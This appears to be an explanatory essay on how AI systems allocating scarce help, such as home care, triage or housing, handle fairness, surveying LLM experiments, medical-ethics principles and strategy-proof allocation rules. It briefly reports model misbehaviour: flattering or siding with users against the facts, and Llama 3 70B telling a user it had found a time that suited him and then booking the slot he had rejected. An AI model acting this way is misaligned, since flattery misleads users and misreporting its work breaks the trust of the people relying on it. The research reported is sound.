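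The models' final judgements were about equally accurate whether the simulated writer was neutral, apologetic or defensive. This is mildly reassuring, since being defensive is one way of being loud. But the writer was in the wrong in only 14 of the 100 posts, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The writer's manner did change what the models said in their replies. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the replies in those 14 cases. When models took a defensive writer's side or comforted them, it judged that the facts did not support this 72% of the time, compared with 60% for neutral writers and 56% for apologetic ones. In one example of unearned comfort, a small Llama model told a writer who was sorry for texting somebody in the middle of the night that they had done nothing wrong.

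Samanta and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and others, who found that models may support either side of a conflict, depending on who presents it. If Ana and Ben each ask their own copy of an AI whether they deserve the last hour of home help, both might hear that they do. A company could reduce this problem by giving both accounts to a copy that talks to neither Ana nor Ben.

The usual way of training chatbots may contribute to the bias towards the current user that Samanta and colleagues found. People compare pairs of replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026; not the Yang group that studied bystanders on grids) point out that this training typically reduces everything people want to a single score for a reply to a single user. When people rate a reply to Ana, nobody rates it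 on Ben's behalf. Neither study tested whether training caused the bias.

### One assistant for several people

Yang, Zhu and their co-authors tested 26 models on serving several people at once in three kinds of office task. In the first, two to ten colleagues give the model instructions, and it must follow the higher-ranking person when instructions conflict. In the second, the model has confidential information that it may share only with people on a list. In the third, it must find a meeting time that suits everyone who has to attend.

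These tasks test whether a model can keep track of who wants what and apply a rule to everyone, which a fair carer also has to do. None of the tasks involves dividing scarce help by need. The table gives results for five of the models. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of the requirements in the instructions that each model met.

| Model | Instructions that agree | Instructions that conflict | Meetings arranged successfully |
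|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94 | 91 | 80 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94 | 87 | 69 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92 | 82 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | 50 | 59 |

All of these models seem to do worse when requests conflict, but part of the drop is apparently because those tasks were harder to begin with, at least for the stronger models. The researchers also gave four models only the top-ranking person's request. On the tasks that had involved a conflict, two weaker models improved by 6 and 11 points, GPT-5.2 did about as well as before, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse. Even without the conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67% on these requests, compared with 87% on single requests from the other set.

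The evidence from the meetings is more convincing. When Yang and colleagues kept everyone's availability the same but let one organiser speak for the whole group, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in all four models they tested. The models therefore had less trouble with several people's constraints than with several people who each spoke for themselves. Success also fell as groups grew from 2 people to 20.

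In one example, Llama 3 70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30. A man called Rupert replied that he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00 that day because of critical system maintenance. The model replied that it had found a time that worked for him and booked 10:30. Unlike Balogh's small network, which could not represent a second thirsty person, this model had received Rupert's objection and overrode it.

### Whether assertive people get their way

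Yang and colleagues conjecture that models with no rule for settling conflicts may "favor assertive wording", but none of their experiments gives two people equal claims and makes one of them more assertive.

The closest test is a version of the confidentiality task in which people who are not on the list of those allowed to see the information press the model or claim urgency. This made little difference to how well the models protected the information. But the models could use the list to refuse everyone else, whatever their tone. A carer deciding who gets its last hour has no such list, and pressure might matter more when the decision requires judgement.

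Longer conversations weakened protection of the information more than pressure did. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting it fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing, but it also failed to serve about four in ten of the people who were entitled to the information. An AI that resists persistent people only by becoming stricter can harm those with a good claim.

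Rank could also override an explicit rule. In one version of the first task, the researchers gave the most authority to someone with a junior title, such as intern, and told the models that titles did not count. Three of the four models did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 7 points worse, probably because seniority still had some influence on its responses.

Yang and colleagues already have some of what they need to test their conjecture. They gave their simulated users different temperaments, including calm, impatient, aggressive and reserved, but do not compare how users of each temperament fared. Somebody could rerun the published meeting scenarios and count how often aggressive colleagues got their preferred time and reserved ones did not.

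### Ranking households for housing

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision closer to the one about Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Homelessness services in St. Louis have too few places in transitional housing, which provides long-term accommodation and support. Households that don't get a place usually go to an emergency shelter.

The researchers first showed eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get housing. When the models saw only predictions of how likely each household was to need homelessness services again, seven mostly chose the household with the lower risk, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always chose the one with the higher risk. When the models saw only details such as income, disability and number of children, they did not consistently favor either the higher-risk or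 the lower-risk household. Ordinary people shown the same pairs in an earlier experiment had made similarly mixed choices.

Most of these models thus favoured the household with better prospects without being instructed to, though American homelessness services are supposed to give priority to the most vulnerable. Good prospects also don't guarantee a large benefit, since a low-risk household might have managed without the housing. If an organisation asks a model whom to help first without saying what should count, the answer will reflect whatever preference the model already has.

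Pokharel and colleagues then used real questionnaires from people seeking help. To keep the records confidential, they used only models that could run on their own machines, Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Each model compared about 40% of all possible pairs of households, and they combined its answers into a ranking. Then they repeated the procedure. The table shows how similar the two rankings were, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

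| Group | Households | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could have been almost anywhere on its second. The rankings also correlated weakly with the official vulnerability scores, at between −0.20 and 0.22. This is weaker evidence against the models than their inconsistency, because critics say the official questionnaire is biased and oversimplifies people's needs.

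Unanswered questions were among the features most strongly related to a household's place in several of the rankings, sometimes moving it up and sometimes down. People who are ashamed or exhausted may leave many questions blank, which could have helped or hurt them more or less at random with these models.

### Preferences that go in a circle

A model can contradict itself even within a single run. For example, when comparing people two at a time, it might put Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Chloe, and Chloe ahead of Ana. No ranking fits all three answers. Statisticians call this a circular triad.

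If one hour of help is left and the AI chooses by knockout, the result depends on which two people it happens to compare first:

| First comparison | Winner | Winner then faces | Who gets the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Ana | Chloe | Chloe |
| Ben and Chloe | Ben | Ana | Ana |
| Chloe and Ana | Chloe | Ben | Ben |

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is unfair. Each person's place depends on how the procedure happens to resolve the contradictions, and nothing about the person justifies it. If Ben asked why Chloe got the hour, the only true answer would be that the computer compared him with Ana first. A lottery is arbitrary too, but everyone knows it is a lottery and has the same chance. The arbitrariness matters more when one system decides for a whole city, because people cannot hope for a different judge next time.

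The researchers measure circularity with a formula from 1940:

consistency = 1 − (number of circular triads ÷ largest possible number)

Suppose Dev joins the other three and loses every comparison. The four people form four groups of three, and only the group without Dev is circular. At most two of the four groups can be circular, so the consistency is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. With many people, consistency is about 1 − 4r, where r is the share of groups of three that are circular. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would make about a quarter of the groups circular and score about 0.

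A high score does not guarantee a stable ranking. An AI that put everyone in a new random order on each run and answered every comparison from that order would never contradict itself within a run, but its ranking would change each time. Pokharel and colleagues also measured how similar the rankings were between runs. They tested three small models on four datasets drawn from the St. Louis households and emergency department patients.

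Llama 3 8B contradicted itself least in all four. Qwen2.5-7B gave the most stable rankings in all four but contradicted itself most in three of them. An organisation that checked only for contradictions would therefore choose Llama 3 8B, while one that checked only for stable rankings would choose Qwen2.5-7B.

The share of circular triads also stayed about the same as the groups grew. If the models' choices were inconsistent only between people with nearly equal needs, the share would have shrunk, because most pairs in a large group differ widely in need. The choices seem to have been inconsistent in clear cases as well as close ones.

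Because the share is constant, an organisation can have a model compare every pair among 30 people (435 comparisons) and learn roughly how often it would contradict itself with hundreds of people. More comparisons will not fix frequent contradictions, but they should help if contradictions are rare and the rankings still change between runs. Neither check would catch a model that put every loud person ahead of every quiet one, because its rankings would be perfectly consistent.

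### A direct test of loudness

Most of these experiments used models well behind the best now available. The Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in *BayesBench* date from 2024, and the rankings of households came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The studies of emergency interviews and office tasks used much newer models, such as GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the six studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026. Those three might well do better, especially at ranking consistently, but this would need to be tested. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were far more capable than the models in *BayesBench* and still made poor use of what patients said later on.

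It would be fairly easy to test directly whether sounding desperate gets people more help. Researchers could take pairs of patients whom clinicians consider equally urgent and write a calm and a desperate message for each patient, containing the same facts. The model would see the calm message from one patient and the desperate message from the other, then assign a single appointment. Each patient would be the calm one half the time, and the calm message would come first half the time. If tone made no difference, the desperate patient would get the appointment in about half of the trials. With 100 pairs, chance alone could easily give the desperate patient anywhere from 40 to 60 appointments, so detecting a small effect would take something like 1,000 pairs.

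The researchers could then raise the calm patient's urgency by one level and see how often the AI still chose the desperate one. This would measure how much difference in need a desperate tone can outweigh, which matters more than how the AI chooses between equally urgent patients.

A separate test should measure the effect of persistence. One patient could send a single message, while the other sends three or ten messages that add no new facts. Some of the extra messages should be about a harmless topic, such as the weather, because the models in the study of children's triage seem to have reacted to almost any added text.

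Researchers could also compare two ways of organising the work. In one, a single copy of the model sees both patients. In the other, each patient talks to a separate copy that rates only that person, and software then gives the appointment to whoever has the higher rating. Separate copies could not notice that both patients had reported the same symptoms. But a desperate message might stand out more to a single copy, which would see it next to a calm one.

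In these tests, a desperate tone is no evidence of greater need, because the researchers kept the facts identical. Outside the tests, desperation is often some evidence of need, as begging is of hunger, so a model that ignored tone entirely might also make mistakes. To learn how much weight tone deserves, researchers would have to compare real patients' messages with what doctors later found.

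## Principles for deciding who is helped first

Even if a carer knew exactly how badly off each person was, regardless of their tone, it would still have to decide whom to help first. The American Medical Association's principles of ethics promise each patient "a full measure of service and devotion". *Resource Allocation*, Jonsen and Edwards's introduction for medical students, opens with that promise because shortages of beds, drugs or doctors' time so often make it impossible to keep.

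Deciding who is helped first requires an appeal to values, though doctors sometimes hope that "medical need" will settle the matter. Medical facts can show how long a new liver would keep a patient alive, but not whether she should get it ahead of somebody younger.

### Four kinds of principle

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sort the usual principles for allocating organs, intensive-care beds and pandemic vaccines into four groups: equal treatment, priority to the worst off, the greatest total benefit, and social usefulness. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, though it may still work in combination with others. They call a principle flawed if it gives weight to something that should not matter, a problem that adding other principles won't fix.

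When a resource can't be divided, as with a donor heart, a lottery can treat patients equally by giving each the same chance of getting it. A lottery gives equal weight to each person's wish to stay alive. It is also quick and hard to corrupt, and the carer needs to know very little about the people involved. But a lottery is as likely to pick a patient who would gain four months of life as one who would gain forty years.

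Many people in health care prefer to serve whoever arrives first. The American Thoracic Society defended this as "a natural lottery". Serving people in order of arrival also spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. Persad and colleagues reject it because people do not arrive at random. Those who are well informed, travel quickly and don't have to find childcare get there sooner. A cleaner who can ring the nurse only on busy afternoons is at a similar disadvantage.

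Priority to the worst off usually means treating the sickest first, as emergency departments do. The best argument for this is that healthier patients may recover unaided or get help later. Treating the sickest first works badly when the shortage never ends. Suppose one liver is available for two patients, one acutely ill and the other with liver disease that is still progressing. If the acutely ill patient gets it, the other may end up worse off when his own liver fails, and saving him then will mean using a liver that someone else needs. A carer that counts future need partly avoids this mistake.

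Sickest-first treatment draws on what Jonsen called the rule of rescue, the strong feeling that we must save an identifiable person from imminent death, whatever the cost. People would think badly of a town that left a child down a well because spending the money on fences would do more good. But we feel this only about people we can identify. An hour a week spent reminding diabetics to reorder their insulin might prevent more emergencies than the same hour could resolve, but nobody would know which people had been spared one.

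Some people regard the young as the worst off, because someone who dies at 20 has had few years of life. Favouring the young also differs from favouring one race or sex, because everyone who is 65 was once 25. But a strict youngest-first rule would put a two-month-old baby ahead of a 20-year-old woman, and most people think the woman's death would be worse.

The greatest total benefit might mean the most lives saved or the most years of life saved. Saving five people instead of one seems to need no defence, and counting lives avoids comparing the value of different lives. But the two measures can conflict. If a doctor can save either three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10 years or one 20-year-old who would live another 60, choosing the three saves more lives but 30 fewer years of life.

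Health economists often adjust the years of life gained for their quality. On a scale that Britain's National Health Service has used, ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 years in perfect health. By this measure, the same treatment does less good for a disabled patient, who may value her extra years just as much as anyone. Adding up the benefits can also hide how much each patient gains. Suppose an operation for appendicitis is worth 20 quality-adjusted years to one patient, and capping a tooth is worth a hundredth of a year. Capping 2,000 teeth then counts as much as one operation, even though the patient might die without the operation.

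The principle of social usefulness gives priority to people who will help others or already have. In a flu pandemic, giving the first vaccines to the workers who make them saves more lives, and it does not imply that their lives are worth more. Living organ donors have a good claim to an organ if they later need one. The principle was applied badly in Seattle in the 1960s, where committees chose patients for the few dialysis machines partly by social worth and favoured parents and churchgoers. Critics said a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly there. A company's AI could even more easily come to favour people who are useful to the company rather than to society.

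Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. They reject helping people in order of arrival or sickest first, and combine most of the other principles in a "complete lives system" that gives the best chances to people between about 15 and 40. The public may also prefer a mixture. In Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, small groups who discussed four hypothetical patients seemed to support a combination of need, total benefit and equality.

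### Triage during and after the pandemic

Covid-19 forced hospitals to write down rules that combined several principles. In March 2020, Emanuel, Persad and others recommended in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors aim first for the greatest benefit, give health workers priority, and choose at random between patients with similar prospects. They rejected treating patients in order of arrival. They also thought doctors could justifiably move a ventilator from one patient to another who would benefit more.

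Disabled people soon objected to how hospitals might judge who would benefit. That same month Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told hospitals to use a frailty scale when considering adults for critical care. A person who needs help with dressing counts as frail on this scale, even if the reason is a lifelong disability that hardly affects survival. Within days the institute added that the scale did not suit people under 65 or those with stable long-term disabilities.

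Germany went furthest in limiting what doctors could consider. Its Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 that parliament had to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. Parliament passed a law the next year that let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and forbade them to reassign a bed once a patient had it. The ban on reassigning beds brought back some of the advantage of arriving first. Doctors challenged the law, and in 2025 the court struck it down, finding that the federal parliament had no power to make such rules.

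### Whether the numbers count

Nearly all of this guidance assumes that saving more people is better, other things being equal. Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) is the classic denial of this assumption. He imagines owning a life-saving drug that six people need. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an even chance of survival. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

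Taurek begins from David's point of view. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone, even though five strangers would die. Taurek then claims that another person with no special obligation to the five may do for David's sake what David may do for his own. He concludes that nobody has a duty to save the five merely because there are more of them.

If someone told David that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since nobody suffers five deaths. When Taurek rescues people, he cares about what each of them stands to lose, and these losses don't combine into a larger loss that anyone bears. He would count if he were rescuing valuable objects from a fire, because five of them would be worth five times as much to him as one.

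The step from David to other people is the weakest in Taurek's argument. Taurek accepts that somebody may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life. He infers that a bystander, too, may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) sets out the premises and asks whether the bystander might differ from the owner of the arm. An obvious difference is that we let people favour their own bodies, but the bystander's body is not at risk, and an AI carer's never is.

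T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm have tried to show, without adding up deaths, that the number of people who can be saved matters. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, explains their reasoning with three people. Alan needs all of a medicine and Bob needs half, so a rescuer can save only one of them and may choose either. Then Christine arrives, who needs the other half. Scanlon argues that if the rescuer may still choose either Alan or the other two, Christine can complain that her presence made no difference. Kamm argues that Alan's interest in living balances Bob's. Christine's interest has nothing against it, so it tips the balance toward saving her and Bob.

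Doggett replies that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because a rescuer who saves Bob must now save her too. He adds that on Scanlon's view, not every newcomer changes which side to save. If Diane joins Bob and Christine, the rescuer already had to save their side before she arrived, and nobody thinks this is unfair to Diane.

Kamm has another argument, which Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, breaks into steps. With the same three people, it runs:

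- Saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Bob alone, since it is better for Christine and no worse for anyone else.
- Saving Bob alone is exactly as good as saving Alan alone.
- So saving Bob and Christine is better than saving Alan alone.

Muñoz thinks Taurek could deny that Bob's survival and Alan's are exactly equally good. On this view, neither is better, but they might be good in different ways, so that one can't replace the other. Muñoz also compares the dispute to voting. Majority rule and a rule that gives every voter a veto both treat all voters alike, and Taurek's view resembles the veto rule. Believing that people matter equally therefore doesn't settle whether numbers count. Muñoz still finds Taurek's view close to incredible. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, says that Scanlon's argument has not persuaded its critics.

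For an organisation that serves the public, a better argument for helping the larger group is that people would accept this policy in advance. Taurek himself discusses islanders who bought a rescue boat together and have a policy for using it, a case that Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists among its key points. Suppose six people share the drug and know that one of them will need all of it, but not which one. A coin toss would give each person a one in two chance of being saved, while a policy of saving the larger group would give each a five in six chance, so they all have reason to choose that policy. People who fund a shared AI service through taxes or subscriptions are in much the same position. The argument is weaker for somebody who already knows that their rare illness will always put them in the minority.

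The number of people in a group can matter without always determining who should be helped first. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a coin toss might be the right way to choose between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001 others, because giving everyone a chance could matter more than saving one extra person.

### Many small benefits against one large one

An AI that millions of people depend on will often have to weigh a small benefit to many people against a large benefit to one. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, discuss Scanlon's example of Jones, who is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television station. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of the World Cup final. Most people would rescue him however many viewers were watching. But many of the same people would prevent 1,000 cases of full-body paralysis rather than one death.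 So they think enough cases of a harm as serious as paralysis can outweigh a death, but missing part of a match is too small a harm to count against rescuing Jones, however many people miss it.

In a harder case, from Kamm, you can either save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm would toss a coin because, as Bourguignon and Mossé explain, choosing the second option for the sake of the sore throat would deprive the first person of a 50% chance of living, and no number of cured sore throats outweighs that.

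Their explanation also gives an answer in a more complicated case. Suppose that one death weighs as much as ten severe illnesses, and ten severe illnesses weigh as much as 1,000 mild ones, but that mild illnesses are too small to count against a death. A carer should then save a dying person rather than cure 1,001 mild illnesses. Now add ten severely ill people to each side. According to some theories, the ten on the side of the mildly ill cancel out the death, the 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the ten severe ones left on the other side, and the carer should switch to helping the side with the mildly ill, even though the same addition was made to both sides. Bourguignon and Mossé object that a single mild illness, the one above 1,000, would then deprive the dying person of an even chance of living.

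It is unclear how much a fair chance of being helped matters when that chance is tiny. If a million people need one treatment, each has a fair chance of one in a million, and relieving someone's sore throat might matter more than preserving one person's chance. But taking even that tiny chance from each of a million people might be worse than taking a large chance from one person.

### Lotteries as fairness to claims

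The philosopher and economist John Broome has an influential account of why lotteries are fair. It is based on claims, which are reasons to give people something because we owe it to them. For instance, parents owe their children attention, and doctors owe sick people treatment. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on this account, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so two people with equal claims to a cake should each get half.

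When two people have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either treats them unequally. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, but it would waste the kidney. A lottery is a compromise. Only one person gets the kidney, but both had the same chance, so it is fairer than simply handing it to one of them.

For Broome, fairness is one consideration among several, and the good that help does can outweigh it. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway. Fairness may also sometimes outweigh the benefit. Piller describes children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than let a sibling win the toss, and Broome's account gives their preference some support.

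Unequal claims are harder to settle. Broome thinks that weaker claims deserve some satisfaction too, which suggests a lottery with unequal odds. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to giving weaker claims a chance when one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is worth a thousand little fingers, the lottery would give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker asks why they should have even that chance.

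Piller answers that Broome's view doesn't require a lottery here, because the outcome would be so unfair if the person with a finger at stake won. He gives a closer case, in which two colleagues finish a job early and one can go home. If one did far more of the work, she should go, but if she did only slightly more, a lottery that gives her slightly better odds seems reasonable. This is sensible, but it leaves the carer to judge how strong each claim is and when a difference is large enough to skip the lottery.

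Lotteries are easiest to defend when claims really are tied. Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023), in *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, argue that a carer should then draw lots rather than bring in a secondary consideration. Being a parent, for example, should count from the start if it is a good reason to come first, and otherwise should not decide close cases.

### Priority to the worse off

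Wasting help to make people equal is an example of levelling down, which makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Derek Parfit (1991) used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. He described an alternative, the priority view, which holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A carer who holds this view never has a reason to take help from one person unless somebody else gains.

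Parfit (1997) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a father with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child better treatment, while moving to the suburbs would give the healthy child an even larger benefit. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the benefit is smaller, which fits the priority view. He does not think the disabled child should come first however small the benefit, and the priority view does not imply this either.

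Roger Crisp (2003) would give priority only to people below some threshold of welfare, because he sees no reason for compassion towards people above it. Giving a millionaire priority over a billionaire does seem odd. But it is hard to decide where the threshold should be.

### Dividing the ten hours

These principles give very different answers for Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, even if the carer knows all the facts. Without help, their welfare scores are 2, 5, 4 and 7, and each hour of help adds 1, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively, for up to four hours each.

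Equal shares of 2.5 hours produce a total gain of 2.5 × (1 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 17.5 points.

Total benefit is greatest when Ben and Chloe get four hours each and the last two hours go to Ana or Dev, who gain equally. The total gain is 12 + 8 + 2 = 22.

Raising the worst off first takes several steps:

- Ana has the lowest score. Two hours bring her up to 4, level with Chloe.
- Raising Ana and Chloe to 5 takes 1 hour and 0.5 hours. They are now level with Ben.
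- Raising all three to 6 takes 1 hour for Ana, 0.5 for Chloe and 0.33 for Ben. Ana has now had all she can use.
- Raising Chloe and Ben to 7 takes another 0.5 and 0.33 hours, which brings them level with Dev.
- The carer has 3.83 hours left. Each further point for Ben, Chloe and Dev together takes 0.33 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.83 hours, so all three rise by 2.09 points, to 9.09.

Ana ends up with 4 hours, Chloe with 2.55, Dev with 2.09 and Ben with 1.36. The total gain is about 15.3.

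Going by requests, the carer has 10 hours for the 19 requested, so each person gets 10/19 of what they ask for. Dev gets 5.26 hours but can use only 4, which wastes 1.26. The total gain is about 13.5. (A carer can also go by requests but cap each share, which turns out rather better.)

To apply the priority view, the carer needs a formula for how much more a point matters to someone worse off. A simple choice is to divide each point by the person's current welfare, so that a point matters twice as much at 2 as at 4. An hour is then worth 3/5 for Ben, 1/2 for Ana, 2/4 for Chloe and 1/7 for Dev. The carer helps Ben first, but after 20 minutes his welfare has risen to 6, and his next hour is worth 3/6, the same as Ana's and Chloe's. The three then share the remaining time equally. Dev gets nothing, because an hour for any of the others is still worth more when the time runs out.

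A threshold is simpler to apply. The carer brings everybody up to the threshold and then uses the remaining hours wherever they do the most good. The table compares all of these divisions, and Ana ends up with the lowest welfare in every row.

| Principle | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total gain | Ana's welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
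| Greatest total benefit | 2 or 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 or 2 | 22 | 4 or 2 |
| Worst off first | 4 | 1.36 | 2.55 | 2.09 | 15.3 | 6 |
| Priority formula | 3.22 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 0 | 20.3 | 5.2 |
| Threshold of 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Threshold of 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| In proportion to requests | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0.53 | 5.26 | 13.5 | 4.1 |

Dividing by requests does badly on both counts. It produces the smallest total gain and leaves Ana worse off than equal shares would.

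Raising the worst off first also seems worse than the threshold of 6. Both leave Ana at 6, but the threshold produces almost 5 more points in total. The worst-off-first rule produces fewer because it keeps helping whoever is lowest among Ben, Chloe and Dev after Ana can gain no more. It gives Dev more time than Ben because Dev needs an hour to gain one point and Ben needs only 20 minutes.

The remaining choice mostly affects Ana. Moving from the greatest total benefit to a threshold of 6 lowers the group's total by 2 points and leaves her 2 to 4 points better off. That seems well worth it here, but it wouldn't be if helping her took much more from the others.

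### The utility monster

Maximising total benefit could also require a carer to give everything to one recipient. The philosopher Robert Nozick illustrated this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the utility monster, an imagined being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose.

In the example, Ben would be a small utility monster without the limit of four hours each. Maximising total welfare would then mean giving him all ten hours, which would raise his welfare from 5 to 35 and leave Ana at 2. The priority formula would still give him 3.56 hours. Even if an hour raised his welfare by 3,000 points, he would get only about 4.67 hours, and Ana and Chloe would get 2.67 each. This is because the formula gives each further point less weight as Ben's welfare rises. A formula that favoured the worse off less strongly could give him more.

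One reply is that no such person exists, because real people rarely keep gaining at the same rate. The tenth hour of cleaning in a week does less good than the first. But a milder form of the problem can build up over time, even if no single week's division looks extreme. If the four people's circumstances stay the same for 50 weeks, a carer that maximises benefit will give Ben and Chloe 200 hours each. Ana might get 100 hours or none, depending on how the carer breaks the tie with Dev.

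### Where emergency medicine is a poor guide

Persad and colleagues designed their system for allocating life-saving treatment that stays scarce, and they warn against applying it to health care as a whole. An AI carer mostly gives help that it can divide and repeat, and its mistakes seldom kill anyone, so several conclusions from emergency medicine don't apply to it.

The case against helping the sickest first is much weaker for home help. A patient who is passed over for a liver may not live to be offered another, but if Ana comes first this week, Chloe can have more time next week. The carer must still check that the people whose help it postpones aren't getting steadily worse. It also needs to limit the hours it gives to someone who is always the worst off and could use all the time the service has.

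Lotteries are also less useful. Suppose two people have equal claims to one home visit a week, and the carer tosses a coin each week to decide who gets it. After ten weeks, there is about a one in three chance that one of them has had at least seven visits. Taking turns would give them five each, so it satisfies Broome's principle better than equal chances can. Splitting every visit in half might be even fairer in theory, but the carer would spend more of the week travelling.

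Counting the people helped made sense in Taurek's case because everyone stood to lose the same thing. When one person needs a meal and another needs a light bulb changed, the carer has to compare what each would gain. The argument for favouring the young is also much weaker for needs like these, because it is based on how many years of life people have had, and having lived 80 years is no reason for a man to be left without lunch.

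Even order of arrival can be acceptable if waiting does no harm. When a chatbot is busy, answering questions in the order they came in may make the last person wait ten seconds, and finding out who deserves to go first would take longer. The same queue would be a bad way to assign the nurse's visits, since the people at the back might wait for weeks.

A doctor in a crowded emergency department may also have to decide within minutes, with no chance to correct the decision. An AI that plans next week's visits can explain its choice to Chloe, hear that her sister is away, and change the plan. It can also keep a record of who lost out last time. These are good reasons to expect more from the AI than from the doctor.

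These principles don't apply to everything an AI might assign. If it sends out ambulances, it can't divide one between patients, and its choice may be final. When two villages need the only ambulance on the same night, the AI can't offer a turn next week to the patient who doesn't get it.

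## Why a rule that rewards urgency invites exaggeration

In each division of the ten hours, the carer already knew how badly off Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev were. If it has to ask them, its rule for dividing help will affect their answers.

Suppose an AI system has one nurse's visit to give. It asks four people to rate their urgency from 0 to 10 and gives the visit to whoever reports the highest number, drawing lots if there is a tie. Honest ratings would be 9 for Ana, 7 for Chloe, 6 for Ben and 3 for Dev, so Ana would get the visit. But Dev can get it by saying 10. Ana then has to say 10 to have an even chance, and Ben and Chloe have the same reason to raise their ratings. Once all four say 10, the AI is running a lottery that nobody chose, and each person has a one in four chance. If only Chloe stays honest, she has no chance.

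A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Such rules are easy to find if the carer ignores what people report, since nobody then has a reason to lie. An open lottery works, and so does giving everybody the same number of hours. It is much harder to find a strategy-proof rule that responds to urgency.

### Hylland's theorem

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that never uses chance, never wastes anything and can't be gamed must let one fixed person decide everything. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) recounts that when Gibbard then allowed rules that use lotteries, this added only random dictatorships, in which a lottery picks the person who decides. His lottery result assumed that nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes.

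Aanund Hylland removed that assumption in 1980 and let people report how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) applies his theorem to scarce public resources. An allocation is wasteful if another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. If there are at least three possible allocations and people may have any preferences over them, a rule that is strategy-proof and never wasteful must be a random dictatorship.

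A random dictatorship draws one person by lot and carries out their favourite allocation. If several allocations tie as that person's favourite, it draws a second person to choose among them, and so on. The odds of being drawn may differ between people, but they can't depend on what anyone reports.

Suppose each person wants the four hours of home help they can use and doesn't mind who gets the rest of the ten. The first two people drawn take four hours each, the third gets the remaining two and the fourth gets none. Over many weeks, everybody averages 2.5 hours, and the total gain averages 17.5 points, the same as with equal shares and 4.5 less than the largest possible total. But one person gets nothing each week, and Ana is that person one week in four.

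Elokda and colleagues use the example of a motorway with a few fast lanes. A computer that admits cars at random keeps the lanes full, but it can't favour a driver who is in a hurry. If it favours drivers who report being in a hurry, every driver will report the greatest possible hurry.

Each assumption in the theorem rules something out:

- **At least three allocations.** With only two, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. But one visit and four people already make four allocations.
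- **Any preferences.** People may care about every detail of the allocation, including what others get. If the carer knows that each person cares only about their own share and wants a certain amount and no more, other strategy-proof rules become possible.
- **No waste.** A carer that accepts waste can give everyone 2.5 hours every week, even when Chloe is away. It can also pick two allocations in advance and let people vote between them.
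- **Honesty pays whatever others do.** The carer has more rules to choose from if honesty only has to be the best policy when everyone else is honest.
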